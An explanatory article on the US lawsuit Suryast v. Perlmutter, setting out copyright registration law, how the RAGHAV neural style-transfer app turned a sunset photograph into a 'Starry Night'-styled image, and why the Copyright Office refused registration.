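# Suryast v. Perlmutter: the lawsuit over copyright in an AI-made "Starry Night" image

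## What is the lawsuit about, and what does copyright registration do?

*Suryast U.S. Enterprises, LLC v. Perlmutter* is a United States lawsuit over the Copyright Office's refusal to register "Suryast", a picture that an artificial intelligence (AI) app made from a sunset photograph and Vincent van Gogh's painting "The Starry Night". The plaintiff is the company of Ankit Sahni, the Indian lawyer who took the photograph and ran the app. It filed the case, No. 2:26-cv-4999, on 8 May 2026 in the federal court for the Central District of California, in Los Angeles, according to IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026). The company is suing Shira Perlmutter, who heads the Office as Register of Copyrights, in her official capacity, according to PetaPixel's *Artist Sues Copyright Office Over its Refusal to Register His AI-Enhanced Photo*. It relies on the Administrative Procedure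 Act, the law under which US courts review federal agencies' decisions.

Sahni gave the AI his own photograph rather than just a typed description. The photograph's building, sunset and wide sky are all recognisable in the output, repainted in Van Gogh's style. The dispute is therefore about whether someone whose own photograph remains visible in an AI output is an author of that output.

Sahni is an intellectual property lawyer from New Delhi, according to CIPPIC (2025), a Canadian public-interest law clinic that has gone to court against his Canadian registration of the same image. He also revised the 2021 edition of an Indian commentary on copyright law. He commissioned the app, which goes by the name RAGHAV, and then filed applications in India, Canada and the United States "as legal test cases", in the words of a profile by an Indian AI-law forum, ISAIL's *Ankit Sahni*. CIPPIC attributes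 the phrase to Sahni himself. When India's office registered "Suryast" with the app as co-author, he put that registration before a parliamentary committee in a submission on protecting AI-created work, as the trade magazine Managing IP reported in *India recognises AI as co-author of copyrighted artwork*. (Canada registered the image too, and India's office later sent Sahni a notice of withdrawal.)

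Sahni named the software as an author in his US application, which prompted the Copyright Office to start asking questions. An applicant who only wanted a certificate might not have mentioned the software.

### From the application to the suit

The Copyright Office examines each claim it receives. If the material qualifies for copyright and the paperwork is in order, the Register must register the claim; otherwise she must refuse and give her reasons in writing. An applicant who is refused can ask the Office to reconsider twice. The second request goes to the Review Board, a panel of senior officials whose decision is the Office's final one. Sahni made both requests. The dates below, up to the end of 2023, come from the Board's decision letter, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Second Request for Reconsideration for Refusal to Register SURYAST* (2023).

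| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1 December 2021 | Sahni applies to register "Suryast". He lists himself as author of "photograph, 2-D artwork" and RAGHAV as author of "2-D artwork", with himself as the only copyright claimant. |
| 28 February 2022 | The Office asks him how he used the app. |
| 14 April 2022 | Sahni answers with a 17-page description. |
| 29 June 2022 | The Office refuses registration. |
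| 27 September 2022 | Sahni's lawyer asks the Office to reconsider, and to delete RAGHAV as an author. |
| 10 April 2023 | The Office refuses again. |
| 10 July 2023 | Sahni makes his second request for reconsideration. |
| 11 December 2023 | The Review Board upholds the refusal. |
| 8 May 2026 | Sahni's company sues. |

The Board's members, who had the Office's file, date the application to 1 December 2021, though IP & Media Law Updates places it in 2022. On that first form, Sahni described the app's share as a "work made for hire", a category for work by employees and certain commissioned work, and gave RAGHAV's year of birth as 2020. The complaint came almost two years and five months after the Board's letter.

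### What registration adds

In the United States, a person gets copyright, without having to apply, by creating an original work and fixing it. Fixing a work means putting it into a form stable enough for others to see or copy it for more than a passing moment. Under the definitions in the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, a photograph becomes a work once the camera has stored it. The claim to copyright can later be registered, which creates an official record of it at the Copyright Office. Section 408(a), included in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Notice, Deposit, and Registration*, provides that registration "is not a condition of copyright protection".

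The refusal therefore did not take away any copyright in "Suryast." If Sahni is legally its author, the copyright has existed since the app saved the picture. Registration could not have created a copyright if the picture has no human author. The refusal also did not affect the sunset photograph, which the Board told Sahni he could register separately.

The refusal denied Sahni a set of advantages in court. Under section 411(a), the owner of a "United States work" generally cannot sue for infringement until the Copyright Office has registered the claim. The subsection makes an exception for applicants who, like Sahni, have been refused registration. They may sue an infringer if the application, fee and deposit (the copy of the work submitted with the form) reached the Office in proper form, and if they serve the Register of Copyrights with notice and a copy of the complaint. The Register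 then has sixty days to join the case on whether the work qualifies for registration, and the court can decide that question even if she does not join.

An applicant who is refused registration can still sue an infringer, but he goes to court without a certificate and has to prove his authorship from scratch. Unlike a challenge to the Office itself, such a suit also requires an infringer. Jason M. Allen, an artist who is suing the Office over a different AI picture, overstated the position when he complained that its decision left him with "no recourse against others who are blatantly and repeatedly stealing my work", as PetaPixel reported.

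"Suryast" may not be a United States work. An unpublished picture qualifies only if every author is a national, domiciliary or habitual resident of the United States. For a published picture, the test is mainly where it was first published, and first publication in the United States, alone or at the same time as abroad, is usually enough. Showing a picture in public does not by itself count as publishing it. So if Sahni is the only author and has no American nationality or residence, "Suryast" is not a United States work if it is unpublished or if he first published it only in India. The plaintiff is a company with "U.S." in its name, but that doesn't matter because the definition depends on authors and places of publication, not owners.

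The owner of a work outside the definition can sue in an American court without registering it. If Suryast is such a work, the Office's refusal never prevented Sahni from suing anyone, and a certificate is valuable to him for other reasons.

Part of that value is evidence. If the Office registers a work before its first publication or within five years after it, section 410(c) makes the certificate prima facie evidence that the copyright is valid and that the facts on the certificate are true. This means the court accepts both points unless the other side disproves them. For later registrations, the judge decides how much weight the certificate deserves. The jury consultant Lindsay Olson, for example, had sued several defence lawyers for using her 27-page study of jury attitudes. In the same month as Sahni's complaint, the federal court in Washington, D.C. refused to dismiss her cases, relying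 in part on her registration as prima facie evidence, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from May 2026* (2026). This is probably the most useful thing a certificate could do for "Suryast", since an opponent would contest authorship. An accused copyist would have to show that Sahni was not the author, whereas without a certificate Sahni's side has to show that he was.

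Registration also affects how much money an owner can recover. Statutory damages are sums that a court may award for each infringed work without proof of actual loss. On 19 May 2026, a New York federal court awarded publishers the maximum rate of $150,000 a work against the pirate site Anna's Archive, according to the Copyright Alliance. Section 412 rules out both statutory damages and attorney's fees if the infringement began before the effective date of registration. This bar does not apply to copying that began after first publication if the owner registers within three months of that publication. Unlike section 411(a), section 412 has no exemption for foreign works. An Indian photographer who never registers can therefore sue an American copyist, but she must prove her losses or the copyist's profits and pay her own lawyers.

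Under section 410(d), a registration takes effect on the day the Copyright Office has received an acceptable application, deposit and fee, even if the Register or a court finds them acceptable only years later. For "Suryast" that day is presumably 1 December 2021 or soon after. If the lawsuit ended in registration, the owner could therefore seek statutory damages for copying that began long before the judgment.

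### What copyright covers

Before registering a claim, the Register must find that the material is "copyrightable subject matter". Every work must be original, and the vast majority meet this requirement. The leading case on originality is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc* (1991), in which Rural, a Kansas telephone company, sued a rival directory publisher for copying its white pages. Of the 46,878 listings in the rival's book, 1,309 were identical to Rural's, including four fictitious entries that Rural had planted to detect copying. The Court ruled against Rural, holding that a work is original only if its author created it independently and with at least a minimal degree of creativity. Rural's alphabetical list of every subscriber lacked that creativity, regardless of the work that went into gathering the names.

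The bar for originality is very low, and a work can be original without being novel. If two strangers photograph the same sunset from the same spot, each has an original photograph, even if the two look alike, but someone who merely scans one of their prints has made nothing original. The Court added that copyright covers only the components of a work that are original to its author, and it repeated an 1884 definition of "author" as the person "to whom anything owes its origin". Few people would doubt that Sahni's photograph is original, but it is harder to say how much of "Suryast" owes its origin to him.

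Copyright also protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself. Anyone may paint a village under a swirling night sky, but copying the particular strokes, colours and arrangement of a living painter's canvas is infringement. In 1971 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind the court in Los Angeles, held that the maker of a jewelled bee pin could not stop a competitor from selling jewelled bees, because a jewelled bee pin is an idea that everybody is free to use. Idea and expression are hard to separate when one party gives instructions and another carries them out, because an instruction can be anything from a bare concept to a detailed design. Sahni's choice of "The Starry Night" as the style for his photograph has to be classed as one or the other.

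The rules on derivative works also matter because the picture began as a photograph. A derivative work recasts, transforms or adapts an earlier one, and under section 103(b) its copyright extends only to the material that its own author contributed. If a painter turns her own holiday snapshot into an oil painting, the snapshot keeps whatever copyright it had, and the painting's copyright covers only what she added. Copyright in a new version has no effect on the status of the old material, a point that the House Report on the 1976 Copyright Act (reprinted below the section in the U.S. Code) describes as commonly misunderstood. So "The Starry Night" stays in the public domain no matter how many people adapt it.

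An applicant for a derivative work must identify the earlier works and describe the additional material that the claim covers, and the examiner then looks at the additions. This is a problem for Sahni if his photograph counts as an earlier work, because the examiner would then set aside its building and sky, the parts of "Suryast" that most plainly come from him, and consider only the restyling that RAGHAV carried out. If the photograph is instead a stage in making a single work, the building and sky still count. The statutory definition of "created" addresses both situations. When someone prepares a work over time, the portion fixed so far is the work as of that moment, but when someone prepares it in different versions, each version is a separate work.

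Finally, the human authorship requirement limits copyright to works created by humans. If a monkey takes a photograph of itself, for example, nobody owns a copyright in the photograph. In such a case, *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), the Ninth Circuit said that the terms of the Copyright Act "imply humanity and necessarily exclude animals", although it decided the case on other grounds. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. went further in March 2025, holding in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that the Act requires a human author, so a machine cannot be one. The U.S. Copyright Office relied on the human authorship requirement when it turned Sahni down, because it concluded that the app had supplied the picture's expressive elements. But the plaintiff in *Thaler* had claimed no human contribution to his image, and as IP & Media Law Updates pointed out, the judges expressly left open how much creative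 direction is enough when a person uses AI as a tool.

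## How was the image made?

Ankit Sahni gave the RAGHAV app a photograph, a copy of a painting and a number, and the app returned "Suryast". He described the process in his April 2022 letter to the Copyright Office. He and the engineer Raghav Gupta gave more detail in May 2025, in affidavits for the Canadian court case over the same image. RAGHAV follows a published research method, so it is possible to work out fairly closely what the app did to the photograph.

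### The inputs and the output

The base image is a phone photograph. Sahni swore in *Affidavit of Ankit Sahni* that he took it in 2020 with "Suryast" already in mind. He says he deliberately included the sunset, the clouds and the contours of a building, and let the sky fill the upper two thirds of the frame.

The style image is "The Starry Night", which Van Gogh painted in 1889. CIPPIC and Sahni agree that the painting is in the public domain, so Sahni needed no permission to use it. Sahni says he picked it because it has patterns and brushstrokes that RAGHAV could learn, and because it shows a sky and buildings, as his photograph does. CIPPIC's *Memorandum of Fact and Law of the Applicant* calls it a common choice that often appears in tutorials and as a default example in style transfer software. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge's *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2015), the paper that introduced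 neural style transfer, includes a photograph of the riverfront in Tübingen, Germany, redone in the style of "The Starry Night".

The last input is the style strength value, which Sahni did not disclose to the Copyright Office or in his Canadian affidavit. He swore in the affidavit that he chose it by considering how the features of the two pictures would merge, but in the next paragraph he called all his choices "completely arbitrary decisions" that were also the culmination of his artistic discretion. He probably meant that nothing dictated them. Without the value, an outsider cannot repeat the run or tell whether he asked for a light or heavy restyling.

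RAGHAV then produced the picture, and Sahni does not claim to have changed it afterwards. Gupta points out in *Affidavit of Raghav Gupta* that a user can make many versions with different settings and keep the one closest to what they imagined. In his own affidavit, Sahni describes one value and one picture, and does not mention choosing among several. He also states that RAGHAV performed "the interpretation of my inputs".

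### Who built RAGHAV?

Accounts conflict over who made the app. The U.S. Copyright Office's Review Board found no evidence in its file of who had made it or whether Sahni had taken part, and noted that he did not claim to have developed it. The Board therefore gave him no credit for the app's design or for the choice of training images. CIPPIC names Gupta as the app's creator. Music Publishers Canada (2026), an industry association that has intervened in the Canadian case, says that Sahni developed the app himself.

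Gupta very probably created the app, RAGHAV. He swore that he did, and it bears his first name. Deeth Williams Wall's *Memorandum of Fact and Law of the Respondent*, the written argument of Sahni's own Canadian lawyers, also calls him its creator. Music Publishers Canada makes its contrary statement in passing, in an announcement about its intervention, and cites no source. Sahni did commission the app, which may explain the confusion. The dates also fit Gupta. According to his CV, he studied machine learning in Montreal from September 2019 to July 2021, and Sahni listed 2020 as RAGHAV's year of birth in his US application.

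Both men say that RAGHAV uses a variant of neural style transfer from a 2017 paper by researchers at Google Brain and the University of Montreal. Gupta explains the app largely with figures from that paper and does not say how his variant differs from it. The explanation below covers the published method, which is the best available guide to RAGHAV, though the app's code may differ.

### How a program can separate content from style

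Neural style transfer relies on a convolutional neural network, a program that passes a picture through a stack of layers, each with many small filters. A filter moves across the picture and, at every position, records a number called an activation, which measures how strongly some feature is present. The grid of activations from one filter is a feature map. In a network trained to recognise objects, the early layers respond to simple features such as edges, and later layers to textures and then to parts of objects.

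Gatys and colleagues took a network of this kind, VGG, and used its activations to compare pictures. Two pictures have similar content, on their definition, if their activations in one of the higher layers match position by position. The content loss measures the mismatch:

content loss = ½ Σ (F − P)²

P is the photograph's activations, F is the new picture's, and the sum runs over every filter and position. A higher layer captures which objects are in the scene and how they are arranged, but does not determine the exact pixel values, so a new picture can have a low content loss even if its colours and surfaces look quite different from the photograph's.

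The researchers needed a measure of style that ignores arrangement, so they used the Gram matrix, a table with one entry for each pair of filters in a layer. To fill in an entry, the program multiplies the two filters' activations at each position and adds up the products over the whole picture. If one filter responds to curved strokes and another to yellow, a large entry means that curved strokes in this picture tend to be yellow. The entry doesn't show where those strokes are, because shuffling the positions in the same way for every filter would give the same total.

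The style loss of a layer compares the painting's Gram matrix, A, with the new picture's, G:

style loss of one layer = Σ (G − A)² / (4N²M²)

N is the number of filters in the layer and M is the number of positions. Gatys and colleagues averaged this over five layers, from the lowest to near the top, to match both fine texture and larger shapes such as a swirl.

They then looked for a picture that matches both the content of the photograph and the style of the painting, by minimising *a* × content loss + *b* × style loss. The search starts from white noise, a picture of random dots. The program works out which small change to each pixel would lower the total, makes the changes and repeats. Usually no picture matches both perfectly, so the output is a compromise, and the weights *a* and *b* set the balance. A heavy weight on style produces a textured version of the painting in which the photograph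 hardly shows, while a heavy weight on content keeps the photograph easy to recognise but matches the style less well. For their own "Starry Night" picture, the researchers set *a* to a thousandth of *b*. The two losses are on different scales, so that ratio does not mean the photograph contributed a thousandth of the result.

### The faster method that RAGHAV uses

This search is slow because the program has to start again for every picture. Other researchers soon trained networks that restyle a photograph in a single pass, but each network could apply only one painting's style. A later network was limited to 32 styles. *Exploring the structure of a real-time, arbitrary neural artistic stylization network* (Ghiasi, Lee and colleagues, 2017) removed that limit. Sahni and Gupta cite this paper.

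The method uses two networks. The first, the style prediction network, takes only the painting as input. It runs the painting through most of an existing image-recognition network, Inception-v3, and averages each of 768 feature maps over the whole canvas, which discards most of the information about where anything was. It reduces those averages to 100 numbers, then expands them to 2,758 numbers that together describe the style. The second network, the style transfer network, redraws the photograph using the 2,758 numbers as settings.

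Ghiasi and colleagues trained the two networks together on photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and 79,433 paintings from a public dataset. They scored each attempt with the content and style losses that Gatys and colleagues had devised, and adjusted the networks four million times to lower the scores. The trained networks could then restyle a photograph without further search, even in the style of a painting that wasn't used in training. The average style loss was about 19,500 for 1,024 new paintings and 20,800 for 1,024 from the training set. Results for new paintings improved as the number of training paintings increased, levelling off only at around 16,000.

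Gupta reports that RAGHAV's network was first trained to recognise images on ImageNet's 14 million pictures, then trained for style transfer on further content and style images. He does not list the paintings, so it is unclear whether "The Starry Night" was among them, but the method would work either way.

The painting's influence enters the second network through one formula, which the network applies to a feature map after a convolution (a pass of the filters):

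z′ = γ(z − μ)/σ + β

In this formula, z is an activation at one position in the photograph's feature map, μ is the map's average, and σ is its standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread around the average. Subtracting μ and dividing by σ removes the map's original average and spread. Multiplying by γ and adding β, which both come from the style image, then gives the map a new spread and average. The 2,758 style numbers are 1,379 pairs of γ and β, one pair for each feature map adjusted this way.

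As a much simplified example, suppose a feature map has only three positions, from left to right across the photograph, with activations of 2, 4 and 6. Their average is 4 and their standard deviation is about 1.63. If the painting supplies γ = 0.5 and β = 1, the leftmost activation becomes 0.5 × (2 − 4)/1.63 + 1, or about 0.39, and the other two become 1 and about 1.61.

| Settings | γ | β | Left | Middle | Right |
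| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The photograph's own values | 1.63 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Halfway between photograph and painting | 1.07 | 2.5 | 1.19 | 2.5 | 3.81 |
| The painting's values | 0.5 | 1 | 0.39 | 1 | 1.61 |

The values now have the painting's average and spread but remain in the photograph's order, so the feature is still weakest on the left and strongest on the right. Any positive γ preserves this order. A real feature map has thousands of positions, and later layers combine many maps, so the final picture does not follow any one map this neatly.

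The halfway row shows how a user could control the strength of the style. Ghiasi and colleagues found that if they fed the photograph itself into the style prediction network, the resulting settings left the photograph mostly unchanged. They could then blend those settings with a painting's settings in any proportion. In the example, a half-and-half blend gives about 1.19, 2.5 and 3.81, which lie between the photograph's values and the fully restyled ones.

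RAGHAV's own strength control is not documented. Sahni's letter and Gupta's affidavit both illustrate it with the paper's figure of this blending, so it probably works the same way. Williams, a software engineer and AI researcher who was CIPPIC's expert in the Canadian case, instead says in *Affidavit of Phillip Mitchell Williams* that the control changes the weights on the content and style losses. That fits the slow method of 2015. In the 2017 method, the researchers fixed those weights during training, and a user who runs the finished network cannot change them.

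### What the method keeps and what it changes

The method mostly keeps the layout of the photograph. Gatys and colleagues write that the photograph's "global arrangement" survives while the artwork provides the colours and local structures. Training for the faster method also penalises any output whose content strays from the photograph's. The filters in the style transfer network help preserve the layout too, because they are only three or nine positions wide, so each patch of the output depends mainly on the matching region of the photograph. The γ and β settings apply to a whole feature map at once, so they cannot move a building from one side to the other.

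The low building and the wide sky in "Suryast" are where they are because Sahni's photograph had them there. The style prediction network passes on a summary of the textures and colours in Van Gogh's painting, not its layout, so there is no obvious way for the painting's cypress and village to appear in the output.

The process changes the photograph's colours, texture and fine detail. Smooth gradations become strokes and patches like those in the painting, and small shapes may bend or disappear where they conflict with the new texture. The photograph's colours are lost by default, and Ghiasi and colleagues list preserving them as a possible improvement for later work. The network computed the individual strokes in "Suryast" from the photograph, the style settings and what it had learned in training; neither Sahni nor Van Gogh drew them. The parties disagree about whether to call such a program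 a filter or a generator of new images. Both terms partly fit, since the network calculates every pixel afresh but takes the layout from a picture it has been given.

### Would the same inputs give the same picture again?

With the published 2017 method, the same photograph, painting and strength value should give the same output, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers. Ghiasi and colleagues list every operation in their two networks, and none of these operations uses a random number when a user runs the program. Training uses random numbers to set the networks' starting values and vary the training pictures, but the finished networks are fixed. The 2015 method can give slightly different pictures from the same inputs, because each search can start from different noise.

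Williams told the Canadian court the opposite, writing that generative models, in which he includes style transfer, are probabilistic and create a new image from scratch every time, even with unchanged settings. As an example, he showed different pictures that Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image program, made from the same prompt, "An astronaut riding a horse". The pictures are good evidence about Stable Diffusion, but Williams notes that the method of Ghiasi and colleagues does not use diffusion, the technique behind that program.

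Gupta ran RAGHAV again on the "Suryast" inputs for his affidavit and got a range of different pictures, but he deliberately changed the settings. He varied the style strength and what he calls "style embedding exploration", which moves the style numbers away from those of the chosen painting. Sahni doesn't mention the second setting in his account of making "Suryast". Gupta's pictures show that the settings affect the result, but they don't show whether RAGHAV would produce the same picture each time from the same inputs and settings. It might not if Gupta's variant of the method adds a random step.

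A repeatable program can still be hard to predict. Gupta accepts that a user "may not be able to control" what image RAGHAV will generate, and Williams adds that small changes to the inputs can greatly alter the result. Sahni could not have known in advance where each stroke would fall, but he could reasonably have expected a sunset above a building, arranged roughly as in his photograph and in colours like Van Gogh's.

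### How this differs from a text prompt

A text-to-image program starts from words, which leave most of a picture unspecified. "A sunset over a building in the style of Van Gogh" does not specify which building, how tall it is or how much of the frame the sky fills. The program generates these details from patterns in its training data, usually with some randomness, which is why Williams's astronauts differ from one another. Sahni's photograph already contained these details before RAGHAV processed it. IP & Media Law Updates draws the same contrast and reports the allegation that the tool directly edited Sahni's own work.

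RAGHAV requires the user to supply a photograph. If the photograph shows a cat, the cat's eyes will normally stay where they are in the photograph, and the program has freedom in how it renders them. Williams blurs the difference between this process and a written request when he compares style transfer to asking, "paint me a picture of my cat in the style of van Gogh". He says that the AI would then decide where the cat's eyes go, which is true of a written request.

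Sahni made a similar comparison for the opposite purpose, to support his claim that RAGHAV was his co-author. On 9 May 2025 he gave ChatGPT identical prompts several times, including one that asked it to make "us both" hold a glass of champagne. Each picture came out different, with changes he had not requested. But ChatGPT is a much later system that acts on written instructions, so his test provides little evidence about an app from 2020 that accepts two pictures and a number. The two kinds of program have since become more similar. Williams cites research from 2024 that uses diffusion models for style transfer, so a newer app could take the same photograph and painting as RAGHAV and still produce a different picture on each run.

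## Why did the Copyright Office refuse to register the image?

The Copyright Office refused to register "Suryast" because it decided that the AI app RAGHAV, not Ankit Sahni, had supplied the picture's expressive elements. It first refused on 29 June 2022, objecting that nobody could separate Sahni's input from the app's output. When it refused again on 10 April 2023, it treated the picture as a derivative work of his photograph and attributed all the new material to the app. The Review Board gave the same reason in the third refusal, on 11 December 2023, and also described how little Sahni had controlled.

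The best record of all three decisions is the Board's letter, which includes quotations from the earlier refusals. Press reports are less reliable on the wording. PetaPixel quoted the Office's reason as "not enough human involvement", but those words do not appear in the letter. The Board concluded that the picture "does not contain sufficient human authorship necessary to sustain a claim to copyright". Someone can be closely involved in a work without being its author, like a collector who commissions a portrait and sends ten drafts back to the painter.

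### June 2022: input that nobody could separate

When the Office first refused, it had the application, a copy of the picture and Sahni's 17-page description. Sahni based his claim of authorship on taking and selecting the photograph, choosing the painting and setting the style strength value. He wrote that these decisions together had produced the picture, and that it was the direct outcome of his creative expression. He said he had named the app as a co-author because its contribution was "distinct, disparate and independent" from his own.

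The Office answered that the picture lacked "the human authorship necessary to support a copyright claim". It added that the human authorship Sahni described "cannot be distinguished or separated from the final work produced by the computer program".

Separation matters because a registration should cover only what the claimant created. In a comic book with AI-generated pictures and a human-written story, an examiner can register the words and leave out the pictures. In "Suryast", Sahni's photograph determined the position of each part of the image and the app supplied its strokes, so an examiner has no obvious way to register one contribution without the other.

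Still, blending alone does not usually prevent copyright. If two people paint a canvas together and nobody can tell their strokes apart, they are joint authors of the whole. The Office objected to "Suryast" because one contributor was a program, which cannot share a copyright, and Sahni had given the program equal credit in his application.

### The March 2023 guidance and the disclaimer rule

Sahni's lawyer, Alex Garens, asked the Office to reconsider in September 2022. While that request was pending, the Office published a general policy on AI, *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023), which the Review Board later applied to "Suryast". Shira Perlmutter, now the defendant in the lawsuit, signed the policy, which took effect on 16 March 2023.

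Under the guidance, an examiner asks whether a person essentially made the work, using the computer as an "assisting instrument", or whether a machine conceived and executed the "traditional elements of authorship". Those elements are literary, artistic or musical expression, and the selection and arrangement of material. The Office took the wording of this test from the Register's annual report for 1965. Examiners decide case by case, because the answer depends on how the tool operates and how the person used it.

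The guidance gives two contrasting examples. If a user asks a program for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, she can expect a poem on that subject that sounds like Shakespeare, but the program determines the rhymes, the words of each line and the structure. The Office compares her to a client instructing a commissioned artist, and it will not register the poem as hers. An artist who edits an image in Adobe Photoshop, however, remains the author of the edited image. If the artist uses Photoshop's AI-powered features, the Office applies the same test as for any other AI, according to a footnote.

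"Suryast" falls between the two cases. Sahni supplied a finished picture, which is far more than a request for a poem, but he did not make the edits himself. The guidance has no example of someone who gives an AI their own picture and claims copyright in whatever remains of it in the output. The Office addressed that situation later in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), where it accepted that authors keep copyright in their own works that are "perceptible in AI-generated outputs".

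Under the guidance, applicants must also disclose AI-generated content and briefly explain what the human author contributed. They must use a disclaimer to exclude any AI-generated content that is "more than de minimis", meaning more than trifling. The disclaimer can be a short description of the material followed by "generated by artificial intelligence". Applicants should not list an AI system as an author merely because they used it. Sahni had done so fifteen months earlier.

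The Office told people who had already registered works without mentioning AI to correct the record. If they did not, it might cancel the registration. A court can also disregard a registration certificate if the applicant knowingly gave inaccurate information and the Office would have refused the claim had it known the truth.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in the artist Jason Allen's suit over a different picture, bases disclaimers on section 409(10) of the Copyright Act, which lets the Register ask for any information that bears on a copyright's existence, ownership or duration. It also notes that disclaimers are not limited to AI. A publisher that reissues a public domain novel with new illustrations must disclaim the novel, and application forms included questions about "new matter" as early as 1909. Disclaimers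 are required because a registration certificate without limits would make the claimant the presumed author of everything in the work.

### April 2023: a derivative work

In the request for reconsideration, Garens argued that the human authorship requirement does not mean a work must come entirely from a human. He also asked the Office to delete RAGHAV from the application and list Sahni as the only author. Sahni relied on *SHL Imaging v. Artisan House*, a New York federal court decision about photographs, according to Managing IP's *US Copyright Office refuses AI-assisted ‘derivative’ work*. He argued that using RAGHAV was "no different" from modifying an existing image with a camera, photo-editing software or traditional filters.

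The precedent did not persuade the Office, which replied that the photographs in that case were not derivative works and that nothing in the decision suggested the photographer had altered them with editing software. Deleting RAGHAV's name from the form would not help either, because that would not change the amount of human authorship in the picture.

The Office then gave a new reason for refusal, calling "Suryast" a "classic" example of derivative authorship because it was a digital adaptation of a photograph. For derivative works, the Office examines only what the later author added, and here the additions came from "the RAGHAV app, and not Mr. Sahni—or any other human author".

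The two grounds are hard to reconcile. In June 2022 the Office found some human authorship in the picture but could not isolate it. Ten months later it identified that authorship as the photograph, which did not count because it already existed. If the Office could tell the old material from the new, it had separated the contributions, at least in theory. The Office could reply that it knew where each contribution came from but could not separate them in the finished image, but the Board did not give that explanation in its letter.

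Sahni told Managing IP that he was surprised, because the Office had not raised the point in the earlier refusal. The Board's letter supports his account, since it quotes the "classic example" remark from the April 2023 refusal. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Affirms its Fourth Refusal to Register Generative AI Work* instead places the remark in the June 2022 refusal.

Managing IP's *Weekly take*, an opinion column, criticised the Office for the change, since it had known about the photograph from the start. The criticism is fair, but the change did Sahni little harm, because he still had one more appeal inside the Office and used it to answer the new ground. The column also complained that applicants still did not know how much human creativity was enough, and that problem has lasted longer. The Office told Sahni that a photograph, a choice of style and a setting were not enough, but it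 did not tell him what else he could have done with the app to get the image registered.

Garens told Managing IP that if an AI-powered filter makes the output unprotectable, creators in film, video and music will either avoid such tools or use them without telling the Office. He overstated the danger for most productions. A film with one AI-filtered shot still has its script, camerawork and editing, and the producer can disclaim the filtered material. But his description of the rule is about right for a single photo edited only with an AI filter, and so is his worry that the rule gives creators a reason not to disclose their use of AI.

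### December 2023: the Review Board's reasoning

The Board first held that Sahni's photograph is a separate work because it was fixed separately, before RAGHAV produced anything. "Suryast" is therefore a derivative work, and the Board, relying on section 103(b), looked only for new authorship in it.

The Board then asked who had made the new material. Sahni had provided only his three inputs, so the Board concluded that RAGHAV had determined how to combine the images. The sunset, clouds and building appear in the output because RAGHAV is designed to keep the content of the base image. But in the Board's view, RAGHAV, not Sahni, controlled their position, colours and even "whether they would appear in the output".

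Sahni had stressed that he picked his inputs from "nearly infinite permutations and possibilities". The Board considered those choices an unprotectable idea, "an altered version of his photograph in the style of The Starry Night". Choosing a single number for the style strength also falls below even the low standard of creativity in *Feist*, the Supreme Court's telephone directory case. The Board compared it to routine digital edits, such as improving a photograph's colour and tone or removing noise, which the Office also declines to treat as new authorship.

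The Board's decision depends mostly on its first step, setting aside what the photograph shows. After that, the rest of its reasoning is hard to dispute. "My photograph, in the style of 'The Starry Night'" is close to a bare idea, and anyone could carry it out with a different program and get different strokes. Sahni told Managing IP that picking a filter and its settings takes "much more effort" than taking a picture with a phone, but under *Feist* effort does not make a work original. The photograph, however, is expression, not an idea. The Board could call Sahni's decision to use it an idea only because it had already set aside the photograph's content.

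### Sahni's three arguments

In his second request for reconsideration, Sahni argued that RAGHAV was an assistive tool, that he had supplied the traditional elements of authorship, and that his photograph was an early stage of "Suryast", not a separate earlier work.

He compared RAGHAV to a camera, a digital tablet and photo-editing software. He said it "mechanically" applied colours, shapes and style as he directed, much as Photoshop adds red and blue shades to a photograph on command. The Board found that this "inaccurately minimizes RAGHAV's role", because the app generates a new image whose appearance depends on how the model works and what it learned in training.

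The Board was right about the strokes, but RAGHAV differs from Photoshop in how much of the result the user specifies, not in generating new pixels, since ordinary editing software also calculates new pixel values. A user who asks Photoshop for a red tint of a certain strength has specified the change almost completely, while one who gives RAGHAV "The Starry Night" has specified a palette and a kind of brushwork, and the network determines every stroke.

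The Board quoted a line from the Google Brain paper behind RAGHAV about a model that can "predict stylizations for paintings and textures never previously observed". This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the line refers to paintings outside the training set and does not mean that the network guesses what to do with the user's photograph. *Copyright Office Rejects Application for AI-Generated Work Based on a Photograph* (Levi, Ghaemmaghami and Morgan, 2023) went further and took the Office's position to be that such tools are "effectively generating outputs at random". The Board's letter to Sahni contains no finding of randomness, and the description fits a text-to-image program better than RAGHAV, whose published method involves no chance after training.

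Sahni argued that he had supplied the traditional elements of authorship. He listed five features of "Suryast" that resulted from his decisions: a sunset, clouds, the contours of a building, a composition with sky in the upper two thirds, and the style of "The Starry Night". The Board's answer is strong on colour, because the process does not preserve the photograph's colours unless the user keeps the style weak. It is much less convincing on placement, because this kind of style transfer keeps the layout of the base image. The Board quoted Sahni's explanation that the output has the same "content" as the base image, but still concluded that the app had determined where everything went. It did not separately discuss the two-thirds sky, the item on his list closest to a photographer's creative choice.

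An error about placement might not have changed the outcome. If the layout came from the photograph, the Board might still have been able to set it aside as old material, depending on Sahni's remaining argument.

He argued that the Office should consider all his creative input together because he took the photograph as part of making "Suryast", like a painter who sketches before painting or a sculptor who assembles clay before finalising the form. He had made the same point to Managing IP after the April refusal, saying that authors produce many intermediate works and that it is "a fallacious argument" to call each one a derivative of the last.

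The Board answered this briefly, citing the statutory rule that a work is created when it is first fixed, and the photograph had been fixed on its own. But the same definition allows for a single work prepared over time, and a painter's sketch is also fixed before the painting. The Board did not explain why Sahni's photograph is a separate version rather than a stage in making the final image, or respond to his statement that he had taken it for that purpose.

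This question rarely decides whether a human painter's final picture can be registered. A painter who works from her own sketch adds enough new expression that the painting qualifies even if an examiner ignores the sketch. The question was decisive for Sahni because he did nothing by hand after taking the photograph.

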